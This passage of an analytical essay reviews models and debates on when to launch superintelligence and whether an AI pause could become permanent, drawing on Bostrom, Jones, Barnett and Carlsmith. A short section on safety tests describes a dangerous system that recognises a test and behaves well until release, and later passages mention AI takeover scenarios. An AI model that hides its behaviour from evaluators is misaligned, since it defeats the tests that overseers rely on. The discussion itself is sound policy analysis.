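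### Impatience, better lives and caution

Pure time preference, applied across generations, reduced the break-even delay from millions of years to about one. Within a single lifetime, its first effect is to favour waiting, because it makes the possible gain smaller relative to what a person stands to lose. Without discounting, a life of 1,400 more years is worth 35 times the 40 years she expects anyway. If she discounts future years at 3% a year, the longer life is worth about 33 years and the life she expects anyway about 18, so the ratio falls to less than two.

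If AI must be launched now or never, a 3% discount rate lowers the highest risk a person should accept from 97% to 44%. Bostrom doesn't give the 44% figure, but it follows from his assumptions and agrees with the tables in his appendix, where a person with this discount rate and no hope of safer AI later launches at a 20% risk and never launches at 50%. If the person can choose when to launch, the same discount rate lengthens the wait at a 20% initial risk from 0.7 years to 2.6.

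AI might make life better as well as longer. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, each year of waiting is also a year of worse life, and at a 20% risk the same person now launches at once. The improvement also reverses the effect of impatience. At a 50% risk, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life gets no better, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life becomes twice as good.

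This effect has a limit, because people must survive the launch to enjoy life after it. At a 50% risk and a 3% discount rate, a person should still wait more than three years, however good that life might be.

The third adjustment is for caution. Ten more years probably mean more to somebody who would otherwise live 30 years than to somebody who would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula in which a life of total value *x* gives a utility proportional to *x*<sup>1 − γ</sup>. The higher γ is, the faster extra life loses its value. His main value for γ is 0.26, which comes from research in health economics.

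| Assumptions, with risk falling 10% a year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Now | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | Now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | Now | Now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And caution (γ = 0.26) | Now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't greatly change the results, but the people in his model are not very cautious. He remarks that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. A person with a risk-aversion parameter (γ) of 0.26 would refuse that bet, but would take it if the chance of death were below 40%. At 0.35, the highest value he tries, she would take it below 36%. Someone who would refuse the bet even at a 5% chance of death is far more risk-averse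 than anyone in his model.

The death rate matters less in these fuller models. With 3% discounting and life twice as good, replacing Bostrom's 2.5% death rate with 0.76% changes the 20% case from an immediate launch to a wait of 2.4 years, and lengthens the wait in the 50% case from 6.7 years to about 11.

### Pausing once the system exists

The models so far assume that safety work removes the same share of the risk every year, but Bostrom expects the rate to change a good deal. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones and hope that their methods carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". In his model it lasts for weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress, several years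 at roughly the earlier pace, and very slow progress after that.

In the basic model, the more slowly safety work reduces the risk, the higher the risk at which people should launch. While safety work halves the risk every year, they should wait until it is about 3%. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, they should launch at 19%, and if it falls by 2% a year, at 54%. If a system has a 30% chance of killing everybody on the day it is ready, a year of halving brings the risk down to 15%. If progress then slows to 10% a year, the risk is already below the 19% threshold, so the pause should end. Across eight scenarios, Bostrom finds that the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

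A year of waiting leads to the same number of deaths whether it comes before or after the system exists, but it improves safety more if it comes after. Bostrom therefore finds that if people could also choose how fast to reach that point, they should often hurry. In one of his examples, the launch comes 1.3 years from now, when the capability would otherwise have taken five years to arrive. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down while they scale the system up and deploy it.

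This resembles Amodei's view that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to study. But the case for hurrying requires developers to be able to pause once they have more capable models. A LessWrong commenter compared the plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Bostrom himself notes that a leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, but that any lead is now only a few months. If competitors would prevent the pause, there is no benefit in having hurried to reach it.

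The pause in the 30% example is short partly because of the high death rate. At real death rates, people in the basic model would wait another six to nine years after the first year. If they also discount at 3% and expect life to become twice as good, they should again launch after one year. The short pause then depends more on people's wish for a better life soon than on the deaths of those who can't wait, although the warning against delay is about those deaths. Bostrom similarly says that even if people stopped dying altogether, it could still be best to launch without an extremely long delay, provided that life would be much better afterwards and people were somewhat impatient.

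#### Changes in the death rate

People could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence if they expected a treatment for ageing to arrive without it. In Bostrom's example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is decades away. Weaker AI might instead raise the death rate, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, which would shorten the best pause.

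Several LessWrong readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a treatment for ageing is, though it is the most obvious other way to save the same people. Some also asked about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. He agreed that progress in either field would be a good way to lengthen the best wait. But he said longevity research had been slow, and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics even though existing methods may have a decent chance of working.

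#### Safety tests

Bostrom also tries a version in which people don't know the size of the risk. When the system is ready, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 95% chance of killing everybody nearly always fails, but the test can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

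If researchers could run even such a crude test on the first day, it would move their estimate of the risk from an average of 50% to about 20% after a pass or about 80% after a failure. The best plan is therefore to respond to results rather than fix a date, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. In most cases where the initial danger is not very high, the launch comes within a year or two.

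Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The model also assumes that dangerous systems don't hide their behavior during tests. A system that recognized the test and behaved well until its release would pass, and researchers following the rule would launch it sooner than if they had never tested it.

### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date for the average person isn't the best for everyone, as the examples of the 80-year-old and the 20-year-old showed. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable should also prefer an earlier launch than those who are comfortable, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, which is called prioritarianism. He argues that this weighting makes the best launch date earlier than his other models suggest.

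This depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom argues against treating the old as better off just because they have already had long lives. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because he has lived for less time so far.

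Bostrom gives more attention to what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. This view would make the best delay considerably longer, because the old would gain little from AI and an early launch would put the young at risk of missing the years that matter most. Bostrom suspects that the view is attractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show how they would weigh extra centuries for themselves against a grandchild's chance of reaching 70.

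### The same calculation for humanity

In 2021 Binder published a simpler model, which Bostrom cites as earlier work. The goal in this model is to maximize the chance that humanity survives, rather than the people now alive, so the danger of waiting is the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction. Binder found that people should launch AI when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success equals that background risk.

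If the risk from AI falls at a steady rate, this is Bostrom's launch rule with a different death rate and *m*₁ set to zero. The recommended levels of risk differ so much between the two models because a person is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct.

| Yearly danger while waiting | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000, Ord's upper limit for natural extinction | 0.01% | 73 years |
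| 0.1%, Binder's example | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.76%, deaths among people now alive | 6% | 11 years |
| 2.5%, Bostrom's death rate | 19% | 0.7 years |

Even someone who would accept a 10-million-year delay to cut the risk from AI by one percentage point has no reason to wait nearly that long. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, almost none will be left after a lifetime, and launching then would make sense.

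Binder concluded from the gap between the rows that better safety techniques can bring a premature launch closer. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war will accept more risk from AI than is good for humanity. Suppose the present risk is 15%, the government would launch at 9%, and humanity as a whole should wait for 1%. If researchers publish a technique that lowers the risk to 8%, the government launches, whereas without it everyone would have been safe for a while longer.

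### Growth, income and longer lives

Economists have approached the question through income. In a 2023 working paper, Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. (The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version in 2024.) Charles Jones, who teaches at Stanford, asked how long people should run such a machine before switching it off for good. His answer is that they should stop when

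value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, which is about 6 times consumption per person of about $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth with a 1% yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, and people should use it until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so they should never use it.

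The answer also depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones measures this with γ, which here applies to consumption rather than years of life. When γ is 1, people run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance. The good that money can do is limited when γ is 2, so even infinite wealth would justify a one-time risk of only about 7%.

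Jones also supposed that AI halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth and a γ of 2, this raises the acceptable one-time risk from about 5% to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value in his model the way extra money does, and a death avoided by medicine directly offsets a death in a catastrophe. So in both Jones's model and Bostrom's, most of the case for taking large risks comes from medicine. A person who expects AI to make her rich but not to extend her life much should be about as cautious as people who worry about AI usually are.

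When Jones gives more weight to future generations, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, as longtermists would expect. It rises above 90% if AI also lengthens life, because later generations would live longer too. Both results assume a choice between using AI and never using it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until nobody can lower the risk any further, and only then do a calculation like his. A longtermist who can wait can have the longer lives without taking a 90% risk.

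Jones's later work takes up safety spending, which his first model leaves out. The abstract of his 2025 talk, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from what the United States effectively spent during the Covid-19 pandemic. The figures in his first paper already suggest spending a lot. If Americans value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, or two and a half years' consumption.

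Tom Houlden extended Jones's first model in 2024 by letting the economy grow at 2% a year without AI and letting people pause to make AI safer. Ordinary growth makes AI less necessary, and in the case where this matters most, the best period for running AI falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tested a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause did slightly more harm than good, with a net loss of about 0.4% of the value of the future at worst. In the best case, where people discounted the future little and extra money kept its value, the pause added more than 3%. In August 2025, a correction to separate results on the best length for a pause reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was worthwhile. Because this version measures the harm from a pause in lost income rather than lost lives, it is of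 little use for assessing the harm to patients who would die waiting.

### Footnote 21

Bostrom's models treat the risk as a chance that everybody dies, though he says in footnote 21 that it could more generally be the expected fraction of the population that dies. A LessWrong reader thought this undermined the whole argument. The reader argued that if a 97% chance of extinction is worth taking for 1,400 years of life, then so is a policy that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the other 3% those 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that policy monstrous, yet anybody who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

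Bostrom replied that the now-or-never model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models add some of what it omits. He also thought that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not. Such a lottery would give some people enormously long lives and kill others, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

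The reader answered that launching despite large risks is optimal in the later models too. In the basic timing model, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the optimal launch comes when the risk is still 32%. That is equivalent to about 2.6 billion deaths among people now alive.

Equality explains part of the horror at the lottery, but a weaker form of the objection still holds. A method that adds up expected years of life cannot distinguish the two policies, so anyone who prefers one must have another reason. Jones acknowledges the same weakness in his model, which treats the deaths of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He says many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

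The models also assume that a failed launch kills everyone. Several commenters pointed out that it might instead leave people alive in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. Bostrom notes, on the other hand, that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everybody, and he cites Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, who have both estimated how likely an AI takeover is to kill most people. If many survived, the tolerable chance of launching such an AI would be higher than his figures suggest.

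### What living people want

Other critics rejected the moral view behind the models. One wrote on LessWrong that choosing to count only people now alive determines the answer in advance, and that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have risked everything for a faint hope of immortality. The now-or-never model does imply this. Under that model, people in 1800 should have drunk a potion that had a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 96% chance of killing them all.

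Bostrom answered that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study one part at a time when ethics is complicated. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

A more damaging criticism accepts the focus on people now alive but objects that the paper's models leave out their wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He repeated that concern for relatives largely cancels out, and said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the separate analysis he has set aside. But living people hold that wish, so a person-affecting view can count it now.

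Including concern for future generations could change the answer a great deal. One critic tested the basic timing model on people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they could wait about 11 years instead of 0.7, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%. Few people would give up that much for strangers who may never exist, but some parents would for their grandchildren.

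Häggström, who demands majority consent, suspects that a defender of Bostrom would say people are confused about what they want and would choose the longer life if they thought clearly. He calls this paternalism, and he doesn't favour a kind that offers people radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing everyone. Bostrom has answered a similar complaint on LessWrong, though not Häggström's own. He said that in the surgery comparison the patient makes the final decision, and an analysis of the risks can help her make it. He added that the actual decision about AI will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which way to push.

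### Whether the paper recommends anything

Bostrom states that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The models assume that somebody can choose the launch date, but nobody controls it. He also lists many ways an attempted pause could do harm, which the next section covers.

Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because if readers object that the advice is reckless, Bostrom can say that it is only what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks that a philosopher is responsible for which view he chooses to work out first, and the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. A LessWrong critic expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan without the qualifications, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

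The critics are right that the paper's qualifications are easy to lose, particularly because it includes a memorable slogan. But anyone who cites it as an argument against every delay has also misread it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people still wait four years in the appendix's most favourable case for speed, where life after the launch is ten times better. They launch at once in every version if the risk starts at 5% and falls at the same rate.

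## Whether a delay would end

The deferral reply fails if the delay never ends, because a permanent halt to AI would forfeit the cures too, and might count as an existential catastrophe. In his paper on timing, Bostrom calls this outcome a "permaban". It could happen if a moratorium that a government presented as temporary became permanent, either officially or through repeated extensions.

### How a temporary halt could become permanent

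Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an AI pause might well become indefinite. He noted that some earlier moratoriums ended quickly, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, while others turned into lasting bans. A 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty in 1963, and nobody knows whether countries will ever lift their moratoriums on human cloning.

Barnett saw three ways for AI to end up like cloning. Governments might write an indefinite ban into law. They might keep extending a temporary one, as Germany did after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy grew into a plan to abandon it. Or they might regulate AI so strictly that building it was legal but hardly anyone could do it, which is roughly the situation of American nuclear power since 1990. He put the chance of such restrictions at between 10%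 and 50%, counting any that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed end date, so a 12-year delay could qualify. He thought a halt lasting many centuries was possible but not particularly plausible.

Barnett expected governments to extend a pause by default, because developers might never meet the condition for lifting it. He doubted that they could meet it even in decades if they had to prove a system safe and the main fear was of an AI that hides its intentions. He also expected chips and methods to keep improving during the pause, so lifting it would release years of progress almost at once. A government that foresaw this jump might prefer to extend the pause again, which would make the eventual jump bigger.

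Bostrom suggests that leaders could keep postponing a dangerous launch whatever standard of proof applied. They might act like a swimmer who resolves to go in, reaches the cold water and decides to wait another minute, then does the same a minute later. Even people who don't waver could keep extending the delay. If those with influence over the launch are always fairly young and healthy, each group will see a personal advantage in waiting for decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for delay will have replaced it. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such procrastination, and worries about it mainly where a single dominant actor or an international body controls the date.

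His own timing formula suggests that successive groups would eventually launch if safety kept improving. Under the formula, people whose death rate is 0.2% a year, roughly that of Americans aged 40, should launch once the risk is down to about 1%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, that takes 27 years, and the next group of 40-year-olds would then want to launch. They would keep waiting only if safety research had stalled or if they were behaving like the swimmer.

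The newest argument is about investment. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argued that AI progress has two basic drivers, rising investment and Moore's law, the long-run fall in the price of computing. On this account, investment depends on momentum and market mood, and a pause would destroy the momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, leaving only Moore's law to advance the technology. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and there may never be a better time to try.

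This is a good reason to expect a slow restart, but a weaker reason to expect no restart at all. Suppose superintelligence needs a thousand times more computing than anyone can now afford, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. That much computing would become affordable in 25 years even if investment did not grow. On the impersonal view that is a trivial wait, though nearly a quarter of the people now alive would die during it. The argument also fits poorly with Barnett's worry about a sudden jump. If cheaper chips and better methods accumulated during a pause, investors would have an obvious reason to come back.

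### Reasons to expect an end

Grace thinks a pause in AI development is unlikely to last an extremely long time, because forever is a long time and people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares people who worry about this to somebody on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She also suspects that those who fear an endless pause see present society as far more able to act than future societies.

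A delay might never end even if people didn't forget about AI, since Germans stopped using nuclear power without forgetting about it. But Germany's decision didn't bind the rest of the world, and few people badly want human cloning, whereas a ban on AI might hold back treatments for diseases that many voters have. Grace's point about time is also strong. If there were a 2% chance each year that somebody ended the pause, it would last 50 years on average, and the chance that it was still in force after 500 years would be about 1 in 25,000. A longtermist could call that temporary, but it wouldn't be temporary for most people now alive, because more than half of them would die within 50 years.

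A pause would be permanent only if the yearly chance of its ending fell to almost nothing, which would take very thorough enforcement. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith notes that governments can control access to chips more easily than they can stop people from finding better algorithms. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape control become more useful, which could limit how long a pause lasts. Barnett cited estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halves about every nine months. If a pause slowed neither trend, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000 after ten years. A real pause would slow both, but governments would still have to monitor a growing number of people who could afford to break it.

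Barnett concluded that keeping AI paused for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would make permanent tyranny, itself an existential risk, more likely. One reader replied to Barnett that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause rather than live like that. Barnett pointed out that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. If the reader is right, a pause is more likely to collapse too early than to last forever. If Barnett is right about enforcement, the permanent pause and the tyranny are largely the same scenario, so an opponent of pausing shouldn't count them as separate risks.

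Some supporters of a pause have a very long one in mind. Bostrom notes that the global ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose would be a treaty of unlimited duration. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a global pause that would ideally last decades. People would use the time to prepare for superintelligence or to "fortify" the pause so it could continue indefinitely.

Restrictions on AI could last indefinitely without forfeiting the cures. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. If green-lighting worked, a ban on unsafe AI could stay in force forever while approved systems were used to look for treatments. He expects this to be hard to arrange between countries, because inspectors may be unable to judge a system without seeing algorithms that its owners want to keep secret. Negotiators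 might therefore agree on a halt first and leave the approval rules until later, which would make a permanent halt more likely.

### The chance of permanence that would cancel a safer launch

Suppose again that a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everybody, and that a five-year pause would lower this to 15%. Suppose also that the pause has a probability *q* of never ending.

On the impersonal view, let a successful launch be worth 1 and extinction 0, and ignore the five lost years, which hardly matter in a very long future. Launching now is worth 0.80. The pause is worth 0.85 if it ends and, on the harshest assumption, nothing if it doesn't. The two options are equal when

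(1 − *q*) × 0.85 = 0.80

so *q* is about 5.9%. Anyone who thinks a pause has more than about a one-in-17 chance of becoming permanent should prefer to launch now. But people would still be alive under a permanent pause, and might achieve a good deal without advanced AI. If they could achieve half as much as they would have with it, the figure rises to 14%. If they could achieve four-fifths as much, even a pause that was certain to be permanent would be no worse than launching today.

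Suppose that 0.76% of people now alive die each year during a five-year pause. Bostrom's figures give them an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching now then gives them an average of 1,120 more years, while waiting gives about 1,150 if the pause ends and 40 if it doesn't. A 2.7% chance that the pause never ends would cancel the gain from waiting. The threshold is this low because deaths during the pause already offset most of the benefit of a safer launch. At Bostrom's own death rate of 2.5% a year, the pause would do these people more harm than good even if it were sure to end.

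| Whose welfare counts | What a permanent pause would leave | Chance of permanence that cancels the five-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who might ever live | Nothing of value | 5.9% |
| Everyone who might ever live | Half of what AI would have made possible | 14% |
| People now alive | 40 years each instead of 1,400 | 2.7% |
| People now alive | 40 years each instead of 60 | 28% |

The last row assumes that AI adds 20 years to the life of everyone who survives its launch. People who expect so little from AI would lose much less if it never came.

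People now alive also lose if a pause lasts too long. Suppose the five-year pause might instead last 45 years, by which time AI would be perfectly safe but half of them would be dead. If they expect 1,400 years of life from AI, a 7% chance of the longer pause cancels the benefit of the safer launch. On the impersonal view, the longer pause is an improvement, as long as little else threatens humanity in the meantime. Barnett's estimate of 10–50% covers long delays as well as permanent ones, so it weighs much more heavily against a pause for people alive today than for the far future.

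### A leader's pause, a national moratorium and an international ban

Who pauses affects both how likely the pause is to become permanent and how much it reduces risk. In the pause that Bostrom finds relatively attractive, a company with a lead over its rivals uses some of that lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new laws or inspectors, and it ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too. Such a pause is therefore very unlikely to become permanent, but it is also very unlikely to improve safety much. Even if safety work halved the risk every year, a three-month pause would only lower it from 20% to about 17%. In Alexander's version, companies that take the danger seriously pause together just before superintelligence, when they would have the most capable AI systems to help with safety research. Their pause could last only as long as their joint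 lead over everyone else.

A government can impose a longer pause on all the companies in its country, but it can also leave the pause in place for too long. Bostrom thinks an overly long pause is less likely if officials act for practical reasons than if a mass movement has made the idea of superintelligence disreputable. He also warns that an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less openness and perhaps poorer safety research, and that badly designed rules could add paperwork without improving safety.

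The larger problem is foreign competition. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if the first country wins and 60% if its rival does, but only 10% if both go slowly. A moratorium in the first country alone would raise the risk by ten percentage points if the rival kept going. It also would not block the cures permanently, because the rival would build the technology anyway.

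If both countries slow down, the risk falls by 40 points. By the calculation above, that reduction would be worthwhile on the impersonal view as long as the chance of the pause becoming permanent was no higher than about 44%, even if a permanent pause were as bad as extinction. Carlsmith's odds are only an illustration, but an international ban could still be the best of the three options for the far future, even though it is the most likely to become permanent.

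Bostrom considers a tightly enforced global ban the most likely kind of delay to become permanent, because it would leave nowhere for development to continue. With looser enforcement, development might continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful about cooperation. With the odds in his example, each country can do best by going slowly as long as the other does, so neither has to be forced. This fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, since it will want to race whatever the other does. Bostrom also suggests a smaller agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

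| Type of pause | What would end it | Chance of permanence | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader spends its lead | A rival catches up | Very low | Small, because leads last only months |
| National moratorium | The government lifts it | Higher, especially after a mass campaign against AI | Larger if the country is far ahead, but negative if a more dangerous rival overtakes it |
| International ban | The members lift it, or one of them breaks it | Highest | Potentially very large, if the members comply |

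Even an attempt to pause can do harm. Bostrom notes that a premature pause may seem pointless and make people less willing to try again when a pause would help. If governments ignore calls for a pause and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to those who gave the warning. Leading companies might also respond to a campaign by playing down the danger and sidelining their safety researchers. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and he allows that a failed campaign could do some good, such as by attracting money for safety research.

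A pause can also include its own condition for ending. Alexander had criticized the idea that companies should stop on their own whatever their competitors do. Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a better version would have a leading company stop training frontier models but resume if others don't follow. The company would decide for itself exactly what the pause covers, and would move its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. That would also make wolajacy's AI winter less likely, since the company would keep its researchers and still have something to sell. But Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing others, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

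The immediate pause that Lifland recommends has a similar condition. If talks on an international slowdown failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Both proposals would therefore end the pause if others could not be persuaded, but there would be no such deadline if the effort succeeded. Lifland wants to prevent dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, and someone would still have to decide when that point had been reached.

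## How the reply fared in public disputes, 2023 to 2026

The first proposal for a pause to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and set no end date. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter ended with an optimistic version of the deferral reply, in which humanity would enjoy a "long AI summer", reaping the rewards of the systems it already had while society adapted to them.

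That promise didn't depend on future generations. The signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilization, alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs, but they didn't count unborn lives. Six months is also a short delay. If the pause had delayed every later medical advance by six months, and AI would eventually have prevented all deaths, people then alive would have gained as long as the pause cut the risk of extinction by at least about 0.4 percentage points.

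No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched an AI company of his own, xAI, a few months later.

### Critics who put living people first

Some of the sharpest criticism of the letter came from researchers who had warned early about language models. The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of such models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, the four published a statement rejecting the letter. They called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI systems do now, such as companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they build their systems and answer for the results.

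The charge of longtermism fits the institute, which has many longtermist supporters, better than it fits the letter's wording. But the deferral reply doesn't address the four researchers' objection to existing AI systems, which would stay in use during the long AI summer. A pause on future AI does nothing for a worker whose employer uses current AI to monitor or underpay her.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called it "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them. He was writing for people who build and invest in technology, and he listed existential risk among the ideas that had demoralized society.

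The deferral reply had little chance of persuading Marc Andreessen. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay from June 2023, he had called the fear that AI will decide to kill everybody a category error, because a machine isn't alive and doesn't want anything. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero doesn't believe waiting can lower it, so he would see even a day's delay as a loss with no safety benefit.

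Andreessen and the Stochastic Parrots authors both dismissed talk of extinction and claimed to speak for people alive today, but they disagreed about whether AI mostly helps or hurts those people. An advocate of slowing AI who drops longtermism to win over "people who care about the present" still has to choose between these audiences, because the promise that the benefits will come later reassures only those who expect benefits.

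### A wait until 2100

In 2024 Liron Shapira, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, responded to complaints that the campaign left out the benefits of good AI. He offered an expected-value calculation, using numbers he hoped optimists would find fair. He assumed that superintelligence would have a 50% chance of going well if it arrived by 2034, and a 70% chance if people delayed it until 2100.

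He valued a good outcome in 2034 at the combined output of a trillion present-day Earths. For a good outcome in 2100 he subtracted 1%, to allow for the billions of people who would die of cancer and old age in the meantime and for other suffering that AI could have prevented. Launching in 2034 is then worth 50% of the full value, and launching in 2100 is worth 70% of 99%, or about 69%. He concluded that no reasonable choice of numbers would favour rushing.

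The delay in this calculation is 66 years, from 2034 to 2100, and about three-quarters of the people alive at the start would die before it ended. If only those people count, an early launch gives each of them a 50% chance of reaching the benefits, while waiting gives them less than 20% on average. Even perfect safety in 2100 would be worse for them than a 50% chance in 2034, because only about a quarter of them would live to see it. On the same assumptions, raising the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 70% would justify a wait of at most about 29 years.

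Shapira's 1% penalty is small because almost all the value in his sum belongs to an enormous future civilization. He was therefore relying on the strongest form of premise 4, although he presented the argument to optimists as basic arithmetic. The argument would be strong for a longtermist, but a 60-year-old with heart disease could accept every probability in it and still prefer 2034.

In one exchange, a reader challenged other assumptions Shapira had made. The reader argued that civilization might permanently collapse if it never got beyond human intelligence, and that AIs which took over and filled the universe with something as pointless as paperclips might still have some value, much as Barnett argued the following year. Shapira answered that a small chance of collapse wouldn't change the result, but agreed that somebody who thought well of the paperclip future would have a reason to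 hurry.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for general readers, and its title is a claim about people now alive. Online, they answer the benefits objection with the plainest form of the deferral reply, which is that people can do the job properly and have the benefits afterwards. But they hardly need premise 4, because they expect superintelligence to kill the sick along with everyone else, so the reader only has to accept that the risk is real.

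Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing reversed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reversal was aimed at readers who might think the danger is real but well short of certain. For them, the question of who would die during a global ban is open again, particularly because the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want has no end date.

The supplement also deals with hardware overhang, the sudden jump that Barnett expects if chips keep improving during a pause. Some people conclude that it is safer to build each system as early as possible. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this practically a non sequitur. They refer to Soares's earlier writing on why making AI safe takes serial effort, meaning steps that must be done in order. Extra researchers can't shorten such work the way they can shorten work that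 divides into separate parts. If Soares is right, extra time is valuable in itself, which supports premise 3.

They note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, and then set out to build far more computing hardware. They advise against giving an argument extra credit because an AI executive made it. The same caution is useful for 2026, when several executives began to argue for going slower.

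### Whether AI would cure cancer

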